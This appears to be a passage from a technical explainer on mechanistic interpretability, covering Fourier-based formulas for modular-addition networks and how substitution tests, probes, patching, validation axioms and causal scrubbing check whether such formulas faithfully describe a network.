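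Irreducible representations then take the place of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices, and it is irreducible if it cannot be broken down into smaller representations. For modular addition, each such matrix is a single complex number, a rotation by 2πkn/p, so choosing a representation means choosing a frequency k. By the theorem, each unit's weights converge from a random start, with probability one, to a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image). The Fourier coefficients of those weights, which are now matrices, become rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have, and the output matrix becomes proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Multiplying complex numbers adds their angles, so for modular addition this is again the rule φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.

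The theorem covers two-layer networks with squared activations and separate weights for the two inputs, trained on the complete table of combinations. Training changes only the direction of each unit's weights and keeps their length fixed. The proof also replaces the loss with an approximation that is accurate while the logits are small. I would worry most about this approximation, because convergence happens in the limit of infinite training time, but the paper guarantees that the approximate and true training paths stay close only for a finite time, and this guarantee weakens exponentially as training goes on. The theorem therefore fully establishes its result for the approximate loss and gives strong evidence, but not quite proof, for the real one.

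### A unit that never settles on one frequency

Without these assumptions, a ReLU unit does not always end up with a single frequency. Memana (2026) proved this in August, in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, for a network with just one ReLU unit, trained without weight decay on the full addition table for a prime p of at least 5. Such a unit need not almost surely converge to a single frequency, even if it is active for at least one input at the start.

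In the counterexample, the unit starts out active for only one pair, n = m = 0, and its output weight for the right answer is lower than its other output weights. Any activation therefore makes the right answer less likely, so training reduces the activation to zero. The unit is then inactive for every pair, its gradient is zero and its weights stop changing. The frozen input weights have one value at 0 and another everywhere else. Such a spike contains all frequencies equally, so each has a share of 2/(p − 1), which is a half for p = 5 and about 2% for p = 97. Nearby starting points lead to similar outcomes, so the failure has a positive probability under random initialisation, although the theorem does not give that probability.

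An appendix, which GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited, adds a second case, in which the unit stays active permanently but memorises a single entry of the table. It also extends the first case to ordinary gradient descent with fixed steps. It does not cover momentum, Adam or training on random batches, and the question remains open for activation functions that are positive everywhere.

The counterexample does not contradict the theorems of He and colleagues, because a squared unit cannot go permanently silent in this way. It also does little to weaken the closed-form model of a wide network, because a lone unit cannot learn the addition table anyway and a silent unit in a wide network contributes nothing to any logit. A unit that has memorised one entry does affect the output, so a researcher would have to count it in the remainder. Memana does show that the frequencies cannot simply be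 assumed, and that a researcher has to check a particular unit's weights to find out whether it carries a single wave.

### Searching for a formula instead of deriving one

For most tasks, nobody has a derivation like Gromov's. An alternative is symbolic search, in which a program tries many short formulas and keeps those that fit a unit's activations. Direct fitting often fails, though, even when the underlying quantity is simple, because the activation can be a complicated function of that quantity. Suppose a network has to decide whether a point (x, y) lies inside a circle, and one of its units relies on x² + y². The unit's activation carries the same information whether it is x² + y² itself, its square root, or some S-shaped function of it that training happened to produce and that no short formula matches.

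The remedy is to treat all such functions as equivalent and search for any readable formula in the same class. If one function depends on x and y only through another, the two increase fastest along the same line at every point, so their slopes in the x and y directions have the same ratio. For example, x² + y² has slopes of 2 and 4 at (1, 2), and any smooth function of x² + y² has slopes in the same ratio of 1 to 2 there. The search can therefore compare these ratios and ignore the awkward outer function. This works for any unit in any layer and requires no theory of the task.

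A formula found this way identifies the quantity that the unit encodes, but not how the earlier layers compute it. For a unit that encodes the larger of two numbers, the search would return max(a, b) whether the earlier layers use the top-up formula or the midpoint formula.

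## Putting the formula in place of the network's weights

A formula read off trained weights may leave out something the network depends on. Researchers can check with a substitution test, replacing part or all of the network with its closed-form model and measuring what changes. The idea goes back to research on vision. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights of the image classifier InceptionV1 how certain units detect curves, and then built detectors by hand along the same lines. When they presented synthetic curves to both sets of units, the activations of the hand-built units approximated those of the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

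### The procedure

For a network that does modular addition, the test goes as follows.

1. Use the discrete Fourier transform to read each unit's strongest frequency and three phases off its weights.
2. Discard the trained weights and write new ones from the formula, using only the recorded numbers.
3. Run both networks on the same inputs, including pairs that were not in the training set.
4. Compare the weights, the activations, the logits and finally the individual answers, mistakes included.

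For a network with 256 units and p = 97, the second step replaces 74,496 weights with a formula that uses only 1,024 numbers, one frequency and three phases per unit.

### What the usual measures can hide

For weights and activations, the usual measure is the variance explained:

1 − Σ(trained value − formula's value)² / Σ(trained value − mean)².

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the 512 ReLU units of a network trained on modular addition. For most units, a single frequency explained over 96% of the variance in the preactivations (the sums that enter the ReLU) and over 98% of the variance in the output weights.

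A formula can explain a high percentage of the variance in a network's weights and still have the wrong shape. Suppose a unit's five weights are 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, which is a square wave of frequency 2. The best-fitting cosine of that frequency, plus a constant, gives 1.49, −0.85, 0.60, 0.60 and −0.85, and explains 87% of the variance. For a long square wave, it explains 8/π², or 81%. Someone who saw only the percentage might mistake the unexplained variance for noise, although it comes entirely from the wave's flat tops and steep sides.

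A small remainder can also matter a great deal. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its activations varied most, accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions.

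For outputs, especially when the formula replaces only one component of a larger model, a common choice is the loss recovered:

(L_removed − L_formula) / (L_removed − L_network),

where L_removed is the loss without the component. The measure is 100% if the formula does as well as the part it replaced, and 0% if it does no better than nothing. A bad enough baseline makes any formula look good. For example, He and colleagues swapped the ReLU in their trained network for x⁸, and the average loss rose from about 10⁻⁸ to 0.051, a factor of four million. Uniform guessing among 23 answers has a loss of ln 23 ≈ 3.14, so against that baseline the altered network still recovers 98% of the loss. Its accuracy stayed at 100%.

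Scores can also exceed 100%. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* measured how well heavily pruned circuits could replace the full pathway to an output unit. The median circuit peaked at 188% of the unpruned score, with about 13% of the connections left. A circuit that scores so much higher than the network is not a faithful copy of it. Even an equal loss is weak evidence that the internals match, since *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) found that hidden features and accuracy on unseen pairs kept changing while the training loss stayed nearly flat.

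The most direct measure is the share of inputs on which the network and the formula give the same answer. When a paper reports only accuracies, a reader can still calculate bounds on this share. If the network is right on a share a of the inputs and the formula on a share b, they agree on at least a + b − 1 and at most 1 − |a − b|. Two accuracies of 99% therefore guarantee at least 98% agreement, but the formula might still reproduce none of the network's mistakes. The inputs the network gets wrong are the informative ones, because any two methods that solve the task agree on the rest.

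How closely a simplified model matches the original also depends on the inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on tasks such as bracket matching and code completion, then simplified their internal representations. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on new kinds of input. In some cases only the original generalised properly, and in others the simplified version generalised better.

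### Square waves or cosines?

Anand Swaroop's *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* reports the fullest substitution test on modular addition. Swaroop trained networks with 256 ReLU units on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the 9,409 input pairs for training and the rest for validation. The training labels were all correct in one condition and between 5% and 30% wrong in six others, with 15 random seeds per condition.

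Swaroop separates wave-like units from the rest with a periodicity score, the strength of the strongest frequency divided by the average strength of all nonconstant components. Random weights score 2 to 3, and units that score above 7.5 count as structured. In clean networks, about 233 of the 256 units met this threshold. Setting the outputs of the other units to zero changed the accuracy by only 0.0004 on average. The structured units are the ones that follow the phase rule φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ (r = 0.9986).

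The score does not identify the waveform, though. A perfect cosine would score 48 and a perfect square wave about 16. The ReLU networks averaged 14.4, but networks with GELU and SiLU, two smooth functions similar to ReLU, averaged about 17 though their waves were not square. A little noise at every frequency lowers the score, as the harmonics of a square wave do.

Better evidence comes from the share of a unit's input weights that lie within 10% of its typical high or low value. This share was 68% in the ReLU networks. It would be 100% for a perfect square wave and about 30% for a pure cosine, and it was 27% in networks with squared activations, which do learn cosines. The ReLU networks' weights therefore do have flat tops. The evidence from the harmonics is less clear. A square wave is the sum of a cosine and weaker cosines at odd multiples of its frequency, where the one at 3 times the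 frequency has 1/3 the strength, the one at 5 times has 1/5, and so on. In wide networks, the third and fifth harmonics had average relative strengths of 0.22 and 0.07, well below the square wave's 0.33 and 0.20.

If a typical unit had just these two harmonics, its weights would form a wave with flat tops and sloping sides. About two thirds of them would lie near the high and low values, close to the measured 68%. Yet a cosine would explain 95% of the variance of such a wave and a square wave only 91%, so which description is better depends on the measure. Swaroop also compared the squared errors of the two fits, and in all 15 seeds the comparison favoured the square wave more in structured units than in unstructured ones (p < 10⁻⁵). But because this test compares two kinds of unit, it does not establish that a square wave fits the structured units better than a cosine does.

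For the substitution itself, Swaroop kept each unit's frequency and phases, set all amplitudes to 1 and all biases to 0, and rebuilt the network with different waves. These are the validation accuracies at the end of training:

| Wrong training labels | Trained network | All cosines | Square inputs, cosine outputs | All square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.92% | 98.40% |
| 10% | 55.18% | 99.37% | 99.45% | 95.86% |
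| 20% | 5.23% | 98.15% | 98.47% | 93.26% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 94.32% | 95.82% | 88.75% |

In the clean networks, accuracy is 0.04 percentage points higher with cosine inputs than with square ones. This difference amounts to fewer than three of the 6,586 validation pairs and is smaller than the variation between seeds, so accuracy cannot show which waveform is right. This is unsurprising, because networks built from scratch with random phases and no trained weights reach 97.9% with cosine inputs and 98.5% with square ones at this width. The phase rule accounts for nearly all of the accuracy, and a formula that includes it will pass this test with either waveform.

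Networks with tanh activations reached 99.6%, but their replacements scored 0.8%, probably because the extraction sets every bias and constant offset to zero. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), shifting both input waves by half a turn reverses the sign of a unit's activation but shifts its output wave by a whole turn, which leaves that wave unchanged. Units with evenly spread phases then cancel one another unless a bias or an offset breaks the symmetry. In the ReLU networks, biases averaged only about 2% of the height of the waves, so deleting them did no harm. When a substitution fails, the cause may therefore be a parameter that the researcher discarded rather than the waves.

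### When the formula does better than the network

In the bottom row of the table, networks trained on 30% wrong labels got 0.40% of the validation pairs right, less than guessing would, while their replacements built from the formula got 95.8%. These accuracies mean that the formula and the network gave the same answer on at most 4.6% of those pairs, so the formula is a poor description of the network's answers there. It did recover something real, because the phase rule still held in the structured units (r of at least 0.996 at every noise level).

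Something similar happens early in the training of clean networks. When they first reached 99% accuracy on their training pairs, they got 0.00% of the validation pairs right, but the version with square inputs and cosine outputs scored 85.2%. The average periodicity score at that point was 2.57, no higher than for random weights. In a unit with that score, the strongest frequency accounts for at most 13% of the variance in the input weights, so the replacement discards at least 87% of it. When Swaroop restored the learned amplitudes and biases, so that the replacement kept more of the trained network, its accuracy fell to 55.2%.

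Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. The experiment supports the claim that the weights contain usable frequencies and phases before the network generalises. It does not show whether the network uses them at that stage, and the validation accuracy of zero suggests that other parts of the weights determine its answers on unseen pairs.

The formula would still describe a network's answers well if the network learned to ignore wrong labels in its training data. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks with squared activations on data with 35% wrong labels. With enough weight decay, the networks gave the true answers even for the mislabeled training pairs. They therefore matched only about 65% of the training labels but answered 100% of unseen pairs correctly.

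### Why another team found cosines

The ReLU networks of He and colleagues, by contrast, had weights close to pure cosines. Their main experiment differed from Swaroop's in several ways. It used a smaller p (23 instead of 97), twice as many units, all the pairs for training, and shared weights for the two inputs instead of separate ones.

Some of these differences are unlikely causes. Swaroop tried seven other values of p, from 61 to 149, and the waves were about equally flat-topped in all of them, although none of these values is as small as 23. Width doesn't seem to be the cause either. Square waves give slightly better accuracy in narrow ReLU networks, but the trained weights became more square as the width grew from 16 to about 100 units and stayed that way up to 512. Incomplete data alone is not enough, because He and colleagues also trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay,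 and the units again ended up with one clean frequency each. The most obvious remaining candidate is the shared input weights, along with the much smaller training share and the small p. Changing these one at a time in Swaroop's setup would show which matters.

The two results may also be closer than they look. When He and colleagues started ReLU units with pure cosines, small components appeared in the input weights at three and five times the original frequency, where a square wave also has harmonics. By their 1/r² rule for a single gradient step, the third harmonic should be 2.8 times as strong as the fifth. The ratio is 1.7 in a square wave and was about 3.1 in Swaroop's networks. Swaroop's weights may therefore be cosines with unusually strong components of this kind. This is only a clue, because the theory covers one step and doesn't fully match the team's own experiment. It allows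 only odd multiples of the frequency in the output weights, but they also saw a component at twice the frequency there. He and colleagues show how well the cosines fit by drawing curves over the weights of three units, so they give no percentage to compare with Swaroop's figures.

### One unit in a transformer

The two-cosine pattern also appears in a transformer trained on a harder task. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", with addition mod 59. The transformer has to look up b before it can add. If the MLP then adds as Gromov's formula describes, each unit's preactivation should be the sum of two cosines of the same frequency, one for each number. They plotted this prediction for k = 11 beside one unit's preactivations over all pairs, and the two patterns match almost perfectly. The match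 is encouraging, but it covers only one of 512 units in a single training run, and they give no measure of fit. The comparison also covers only the input side, so it does not test the phase rule, which Swaroop's replacements needed to succeed.

Exoo and colleagues also tested the final MLP in isolation, but they kept its trained weights, so the result doesn't test the formula. They fed the MLP the sum of two vectors, one for each number, in the form the second attention layer supplies. This circuit got all but two of the 3,481 pairs right (99.94%), which supports the claim that this MLP does the addition, whether the numbers come directly or through a variable. Testing whether it adds with cosines would require rebuilding its units from their frequencies and phases and running the transformer again.

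### Controls

The first control is to run the same extraction on random weights. Networks built from scratch with random phases score about 98%, so a procedure that calculated the output phase from the two input phases, instead of reading it from the weights, could turn any network into an accurate one. Swaroop read all three phases from the weights, and the same extraction on random weights scored about 1/97, which is chance level. The high scores in the table therefore depend on what the networks had learned.

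Several seeds are needed because a single run may not be typical. Swaroop's main results use 15 seeds, but the comparisons across activation functions, widths and values of p use only three each. Exoo and colleagues retrained their transformer once. The accuracy curves had the same overall shape, but a different variable caused trouble late in training.

Agreement on mistakes is hard to check because good networks make so few. In Swaroop's experiment, a network trained without wrong labels gets only one or two validation pairs wrong. That is too few for a useful comparison, so the logits for wrong answers are more informative. When 5% of the training labels are wrong, the network misses about 480 pairs, while the replacement with square inputs and cosine outputs misses about 15. The replacement can therefore reproduce at most about 3% of the network's mistakes, even though it follows the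 same phase rule.

Finally, a researcher should examine the remainder, which may contain what the formula fails to explain. Liu and Lu (*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, 2026) trained ReLU networks on p = 113 with up to 80% wrong labels. They split each unit's weights into the dominant frequency and everything else, and ran the two parts as separate networks. The dominant frequencies alone gave near-perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, even at 80% noise. The remainder alone contributed little on unseen pairs but reproduced most of the wrong labels the network had memorised.

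Liu and Lu point out that the split is not exact, because a ReLU applied to a sum differs from the sum of two ReLUs. For example, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. Running the remainder on its own therefore shows only roughly what it contributes inside the full network. The remainder's location also varies between networks. In the networks with squared activations that Doshi and colleagues studied, the memorised labels depended mainly on separate, non-periodic units. Deleting those units lowered accuracy on the wrong labels but left accuracy on unseen pairs high. In the ReLU networks, selecting whole units helped much less than filtering frequencies within every unit, which suggests that the rule and the memorised labels share many units.

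## Testing whether the network uses the quantities in the formula

A substitution test compares only answers, so it cannot test the intermediate claim about how the network reaches them. To test that claim, a researcher looks for the formula's quantities among the network's activations, then changes them and checks whether the output responds as the formula predicts. Changing them is necessary because a network can contain a quantity without using it.

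### Present but unused

A network can compute a quantity that appears in a formula without using it to produce the output. Suppose the top-up network for the larger of two numbers, which computes b + ReLU(a − b), has one more hidden unit, ReLU(a + b), with an outgoing weight of 0. For every pair of positive inputs, half of this unit's activation equals the starting value in the midpoint formula. At (5, 3), for example, the activation is 8 and the starting value is 4. A researcher who saw only this match might wrongly conclude that the network uses the midpoint formula. Setting the unit to 0 leaves the network's output at 5, whereas setting the starting value to 0 in the midpoint formula would lower the output to 1.

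In larger networks, researchers usually look for a quantity with a probe, a simple readout trained to recover the quantity from the activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the products. A probe's score, R², is the fraction of the quantity's variance it explains on inputs left out of its training, so 1 is perfect. A high score means that a linear readout can extract the quantity, but the network's later layers may not use it.

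To find out whether the network uses the quantities in the formula, the researcher has to intervene on its activations. Ablation removes a component's contribution. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes two common forms. Zero ablation sets the activations to 0, and mean ablation sets them to their average over many inputs. Patching replaces an activation with the corresponding activation from a second input, called the donor. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as other names for patching.

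Patching is the more informative test of a formula, because the formula predicts the new output. For example, a researcher can run a network on (5, 3) and patch in the value of ReLU(a − b) from (7, 3), replacing 2 with 4. The top-up formula then predicts 3 + 4 = 7, and the midpoint formula predicts 4 + ½·4 = 6.

The general theory behind such tests is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the algorithm and the network as two causal models of the same process. The researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm to a group of activations, with a rule τ that translates activations into values of the variable. The algorithm is a correct abstraction if, for every intervention i that the theory allows,

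τ(network after i) = algorithm after τ(i).

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the change first and then making it in the algorithm. Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so researchers usually sample some patches and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of patches where the network's output matches the algorithm's.

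The result depends on the assignment. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a researcher who tests the wrong assignments may miss a structure that is there. False positives are also possible, since a sufficiently flexible τ can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

### A transformer that extracts digits

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) give an unusually clear case of a network that contains a formula's quantities but does not use them where the probes find them. They trained transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. D is the position of the digit, counted from 0 on the right, and the closed form is

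⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 255/16 = 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and 15 mod 16 is 15. The formula suggests a calculation in stages: B^D, then the quotient, then the rounded quotient, then the answer.

Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers from different random starts, with N from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. The transformers averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were absent from training, and two of the three made no mistakes.

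Linear probes found every stage of the formula. The table gives the best score for each quantity, with layers numbered from 0. The last column gives the score of a linear readout from the raw values of N, B and D alone.

| Quantity | Best R² | Where | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | D digit, layer 0 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | 0.96 | D digit, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | 0.96 | D digit, layer 2 | 0.50 |
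| Answer | 0.94 | output, layer 9 | 0.33 |

The quantities even appear in the order the formula needs them, but this evidence alone does not show that the transformer carries out the formula.

A high probe score does not show that the network learned to compute a quantity, because for some quantities untrained networks score nearly as high. Darade and Thorat ran the same probes on networks with their initial random weights. For B^D, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one, but for the quotients it never closed more than about 33% at the D digit. The trained score there was 0.96 at layer 2, which implies an untrained score of roughly 0.93 or more. The untrained scores are probably this high because random layers already mix N, B and D in many nonlinear ways, and a linear probe can combine the 384 activations at each position.

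The next test was an ablation. The network produces its answer at two output positions, one for each decimal digit of the answer. Darade and Thorat stopped these positions from attending to the D digit in some layers and left everything else alone:

| Layers with the connection blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
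| all | 32.06% |

The output depends mostly on the information it receives in the early layers, especially layer 1. This does not fit well with the idea that the network builds up a quotient at the D digit and then passes it on. But the ablation cannot rule that out, because probes could already read the quotients from the D digit in the early layers.

Darade and Thorat used patching to test what the connection carries. For each input, they chose three donor inputs, each of which differed from it in only one of N, B and D and had a different answer. In every layer, they then replaced the information the output positions received from the D digit with the donor's, and kept everything else from the original input.

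The earlier input N = 255, B = 16, D = 1 has the answer 15. A donor with N = 100 has the quotient 6.25, so a network that passed on the quotient would answer 6 instead of 15. A donor with B = 10 has the quotient 25.5. The network would then answer 25 mod 10 = 5 if it also took the base from the donor, or 25 mod 16 = 9 if it kept its own.

Donors that differed in N or in B changed none of the answers. When the donor differed in D, the network never gave its original answer and gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. Patching layer 1 alone changed 67.63% of answers to the donor's, ranging from 43% to 81% across the three networks. The connection therefore carries the value of D, and the output positions do not use the quotients that the probes found at its other end.

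This result rules out the only route by which a quotient at the D digit could have reached the answer. The D digit was the last input in these prompts, and a transformer of this kind can attend only to earlier positions. Those positions could not contain the quotient for the requested D, because they had no information about D.

The network could still follow the formula at the output positions, where Darade and Thorat did not break down the computation. It could instead work out all the base-B digits of N before it reaches D, then use D only to select one. The patching results fit both possibilities, but a further experiment counts against the second. Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task without the rest. About a fifth of the connections were enough for 93.40% accuracy, and in this set N, B and D travelled mostly separately to the output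 positions. These connections are nearly sufficient, but other sets might also work.

### States that no input produces

A common objection to ablation is that it puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the network's behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. For example, if a network that does modular addition represents each number as a point on a circle, the average over all numbers is the centre of the circle, which represents no number. Zero ablation and mean ablation would both move the network's representation to the centre.

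In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommended a third form, resampling ablation, which replaces the component's activation with its activation on another input chosen at random. The network then gets a point that is on the circle but unrelated to the current input. Redwood Research argued that this matches what researchers usually mean when they call a component irrelevant, which is that it carries no information the task needs. A component can be irrelevant in this sense even if the network would work worse without it.

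Resampling and patching can still produce impossible combinations of values. At (3, 5), the midpoint network has ReLU(a − b) = 0 and ReLU(b − a) = 2. Patching in ReLU(a − b) = 2 from (5, 3) makes both positive at once, which no input can cause, and the output becomes 6, larger than either number. The formula also gives 6 in this state, so the test is still useful if the formula is meant to hold for every combination of values. It is a less fair test of a formula meant to describe only normal operation.

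*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of transformers in which most weights are zero, tests a proposed circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it. The paper defends this method on the grounds that the unnatural state it creates matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts, and should then hurt performance much more often than help. A circuit that still works has therefore passed a hard test. This is a good argument for that kind of test, but it doesn't justify ablating a component and taking the drop in performance as proof that the component matters, because the unnatural state could have caused the drop.

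*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026) sets out three conditions for that second kind of test, based on experiments with the 144 attention heads of the language model GPT-2 small. The code must remove exactly what the researcher intends. Performance must start above its minimum, or the measure cannot show any damage. And removing the head must reduce performance more than removing comparable heads does, on data not used to choose the head. Without such controls, the largest of 144 drops will look impressive partly by chance.

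The digit experiment deals with the objection well. Patches from donors with a different N or B left every answer unchanged, so patching alone did not damage the network. When the donor had a different D, the output was almost always the donor's exact answer, which a merely disrupted network would rarely produce.

### Agreement at every step

Patching one connection tests one part of a formula. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out what a complete description should satisfy. They divide the network into a sequence of steps and the algorithm into the same number of steps. A function α_i translates the network's activations after step i into the algorithm's terms, and γ_i translates in the other direction. Let z_i be the network's activations after step i, s_i the algorithm's own result after step i, and h_i the algorithm's step i. There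 are four main axioms:

1. **Prefix equivalence.** The network's state, once translated, equals the algorithm's own result: α_i(z_i) = s_i.
2. **Component equivalence.** Applying one step of the algorithm to the network's previous state gives the network's next state: α_i(z_i) = h_i(α_{i−1}(z_{i−1})).
3. **Prefix replaceability.** If the algorithm does the first i steps and the network finishes from γ_i(s_i), the final output stays the same.
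4. **Component replaceability.** If the algorithm does only step i and the network does the rest, the final output stays the same.

Each axiom must hold at every step for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs, so a smaller ε means a better description. The first two axioms compare internal states directly, while the third and fourth are substitution tests.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", and the task is to determine whether any assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies all of them. Each input had ten conditions and up to five variables, so a solver can try all 2⁵ = 32 assignments. The network's accuracy was 99.76%.

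According to their description, the network works in three steps. The first layer groups the input into conditions. In the second layer, 34 hidden units each respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. The output is "satisfiable" if any of these units is active. They wrote two versions of the middle step. In the simple version, a unit is active if at least one assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The detailed version uses small decision trees, which can also include assignments that keep a unit inactive.

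These are the values of ε for the detailed version, as upper limits of a 95% confidence interval:

| Axiom | Grouping | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% | 0.43% |

The grouping step matched on every test formula. The hidden units failed to match on 18.2% of them, where a single wrong unit out of 34 counts as a failure. If the units failed independently, each would be wrong about 0.6% of the time. Most of these errors do not change the output, because one active unit is enough for the answer "satisfiable".

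The internal checks matter because, judging by outputs alone, the simple version would have looked better than the detailed one, even though it describes the inside of the network less accurately. The simple version's final answer differed from the network's in at most 0.29% of cases, compared with 1.28% for the detailed version, but its description of the hidden units failed on 30.9% of formulas, compared with 18.2%.

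The translation functions can also affect the result. α counts a hidden unit as active if its activation exceeds 0.5, but γ gives every active unit an activation of 2. When Palumbo and colleagues removed this amplification, replacing the first two steps changed the output for 24.9% of formulas. Each unit adds at least 2.9 times its activation to the logit for "satisfiable", while the rest of the network can subtract almost 6. A unit at 2 is therefore roughly enough to decide the answer alone, but a unit at 0.5 needs contributions from other units. The network computes a weighted sum, and "any unit is active" is a simplification that works only with the larger activations.

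Errors can build up across steps, so checking each step separately is not enough. If every step fails on 1% of inputs, 100 steps could in the worst case fail on all of them. To demonstrate this, Palumbo and colleagues replaced each condition in the algorithm's first step with a random one 1% of the time. With ten conditions, this affects nearly 10% of the inputs. The component axioms' values for the later steps did not change, but prefix equivalence rose from 18.2% to 21.2% for the hidden units and from 1.28% to 3.15% for the output.

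The paper also includes two informal axioms, which it leaves as a goal for later work. Translating the algorithm back into a network should give the original weights or, in the weaker version, a network with the same architecture. The stronger version is close to the weight claim.

### The same axioms for modular addition

Palumbo and colleagues also checked the best-known closed-form model, Nanda and colleagues' account of a transformer that adds modulo 113. The original evidence for that account resembled component equivalence and component replaceability but did not cover the two prefix axioms. In the new test, Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches, with an ε of 0.03%.

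That result is weaker than it sounds. The axioms require exact equality, but the algorithm's middle step produces continuous numbers, the cosines and sines of the summed angles, so the test counted two internal states as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the numbers to one decimal place, the middle step failed on essentially every input.

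The rounded test is very strict because all ten of the step's outputs, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, have to round to the same values. If each did so independently 70% of the time, all ten would agree only about 3% of the time. But the lenient test comes close to checking the network's final outputs again, and the first two axioms were supposed to go beyond that. For a closed-form model with continuous quantities, reporting the size of the differences would be more useful. The evidence supports the claim that the network computes something equivalent to these cosines for the purpose of producing the answer, but not that it computes them accurately.

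### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing was an earlier attempt to test a whole explanation at once. The researcher states which part of the network corresponds to each step of an algorithm. The procedure then replaces each activation with one from a random input that should be equivalent according to the explanation. For example, if a unit is supposed to encode only whether the first number exceeds 3, its activations for (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable. Parts that should be irrelevant according to the explanation can take activations from any input. The procedure makes all these replacements together, working back from the output, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

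Redwood Research tested it on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. A general explanation recovered 88% of the performance, and a more specific one recovered 72%. These percentages are hard to interpret because 0% is set at the loss with shuffled labels, which is very high for a confident network. At 72%, the average loss was 1.22, more than twice the 0.57 you would get by ignoring the input and always giving "balanced" a probability of 26%, its share in the data.

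A second test concerned induction heads, attention heads that help to continue repeated text by predicting B after "A B … A". The standard simple explanation recovered only 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the explanation to let the heads compare three tokens instead of one and to include some further pathways. Causal scrubbing thus showed that a widely accepted explanation was incomplete.

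Causal scrubbing can also accept wrong explanations. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) gives an example with two input bits, where the correct answer is their XOR. The network outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. Suppose a researcher claims that it outputs the second bit. Causal scrubbing then replaces the first bit at random, and the network is still right half the time. The average loss does not change, so the false explanation scores 100%. Comparing each new output with the network's original output would expose the error, since half of them change. But this comparison also penalises an explanation for leaving out random variation that doesn't affect average performance.

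In another example from Scheurer and colleagues, a network compares two positive numbers by computing 1/x₀ and 1/x₁ and checking which is smaller. A researcher claims that it compares x₀ and x₁ directly. Any replacement that keeps x₀ the same also keeps 1/x₀ the same, so causal scrubbing cannot detect the difference. Palumbo and colleagues note that interchange intervention accuracy has the same problem. Their own axioms distinguish the two explanations only if α and γ must be simple, for example linear, because no straight line passes through three points of the curve 1/x. If α may compute 1/x, the false explanation satisfies the axioms too.

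Redwood Research described several other failures in the original post. The test can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and an explanation can look too good if it leaves out a part of the network that works against the behaviour. The proposed remedy is to let an opponent make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the result most. An explanation can also pass trivially by treating every detail of the input as important at every step, because it then allows no replacements and scores 100% without explaining anything.

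Causal scrubbing can also require too much computation. It treats every path through the network separately, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls it impractical for somewhat complicated explanations because the number of paths grows exponentially. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction, but it is still a demanding test in practice. For example, the circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* passed tests with mean ablation but did not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing.

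A few months after causal scrubbing was published, Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, wrote that it was unclear whether an explanation with a middling score was mostly right or basically wrong. Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network, and later concluded that faithful explanations of anything beyond toy networks were probably out of reach, and that the low scores were part of the reason the team gave up interpretability research. In the same discussion, another researcher reported that the explanation of modular addition held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

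## Proving a performance bound from the formula

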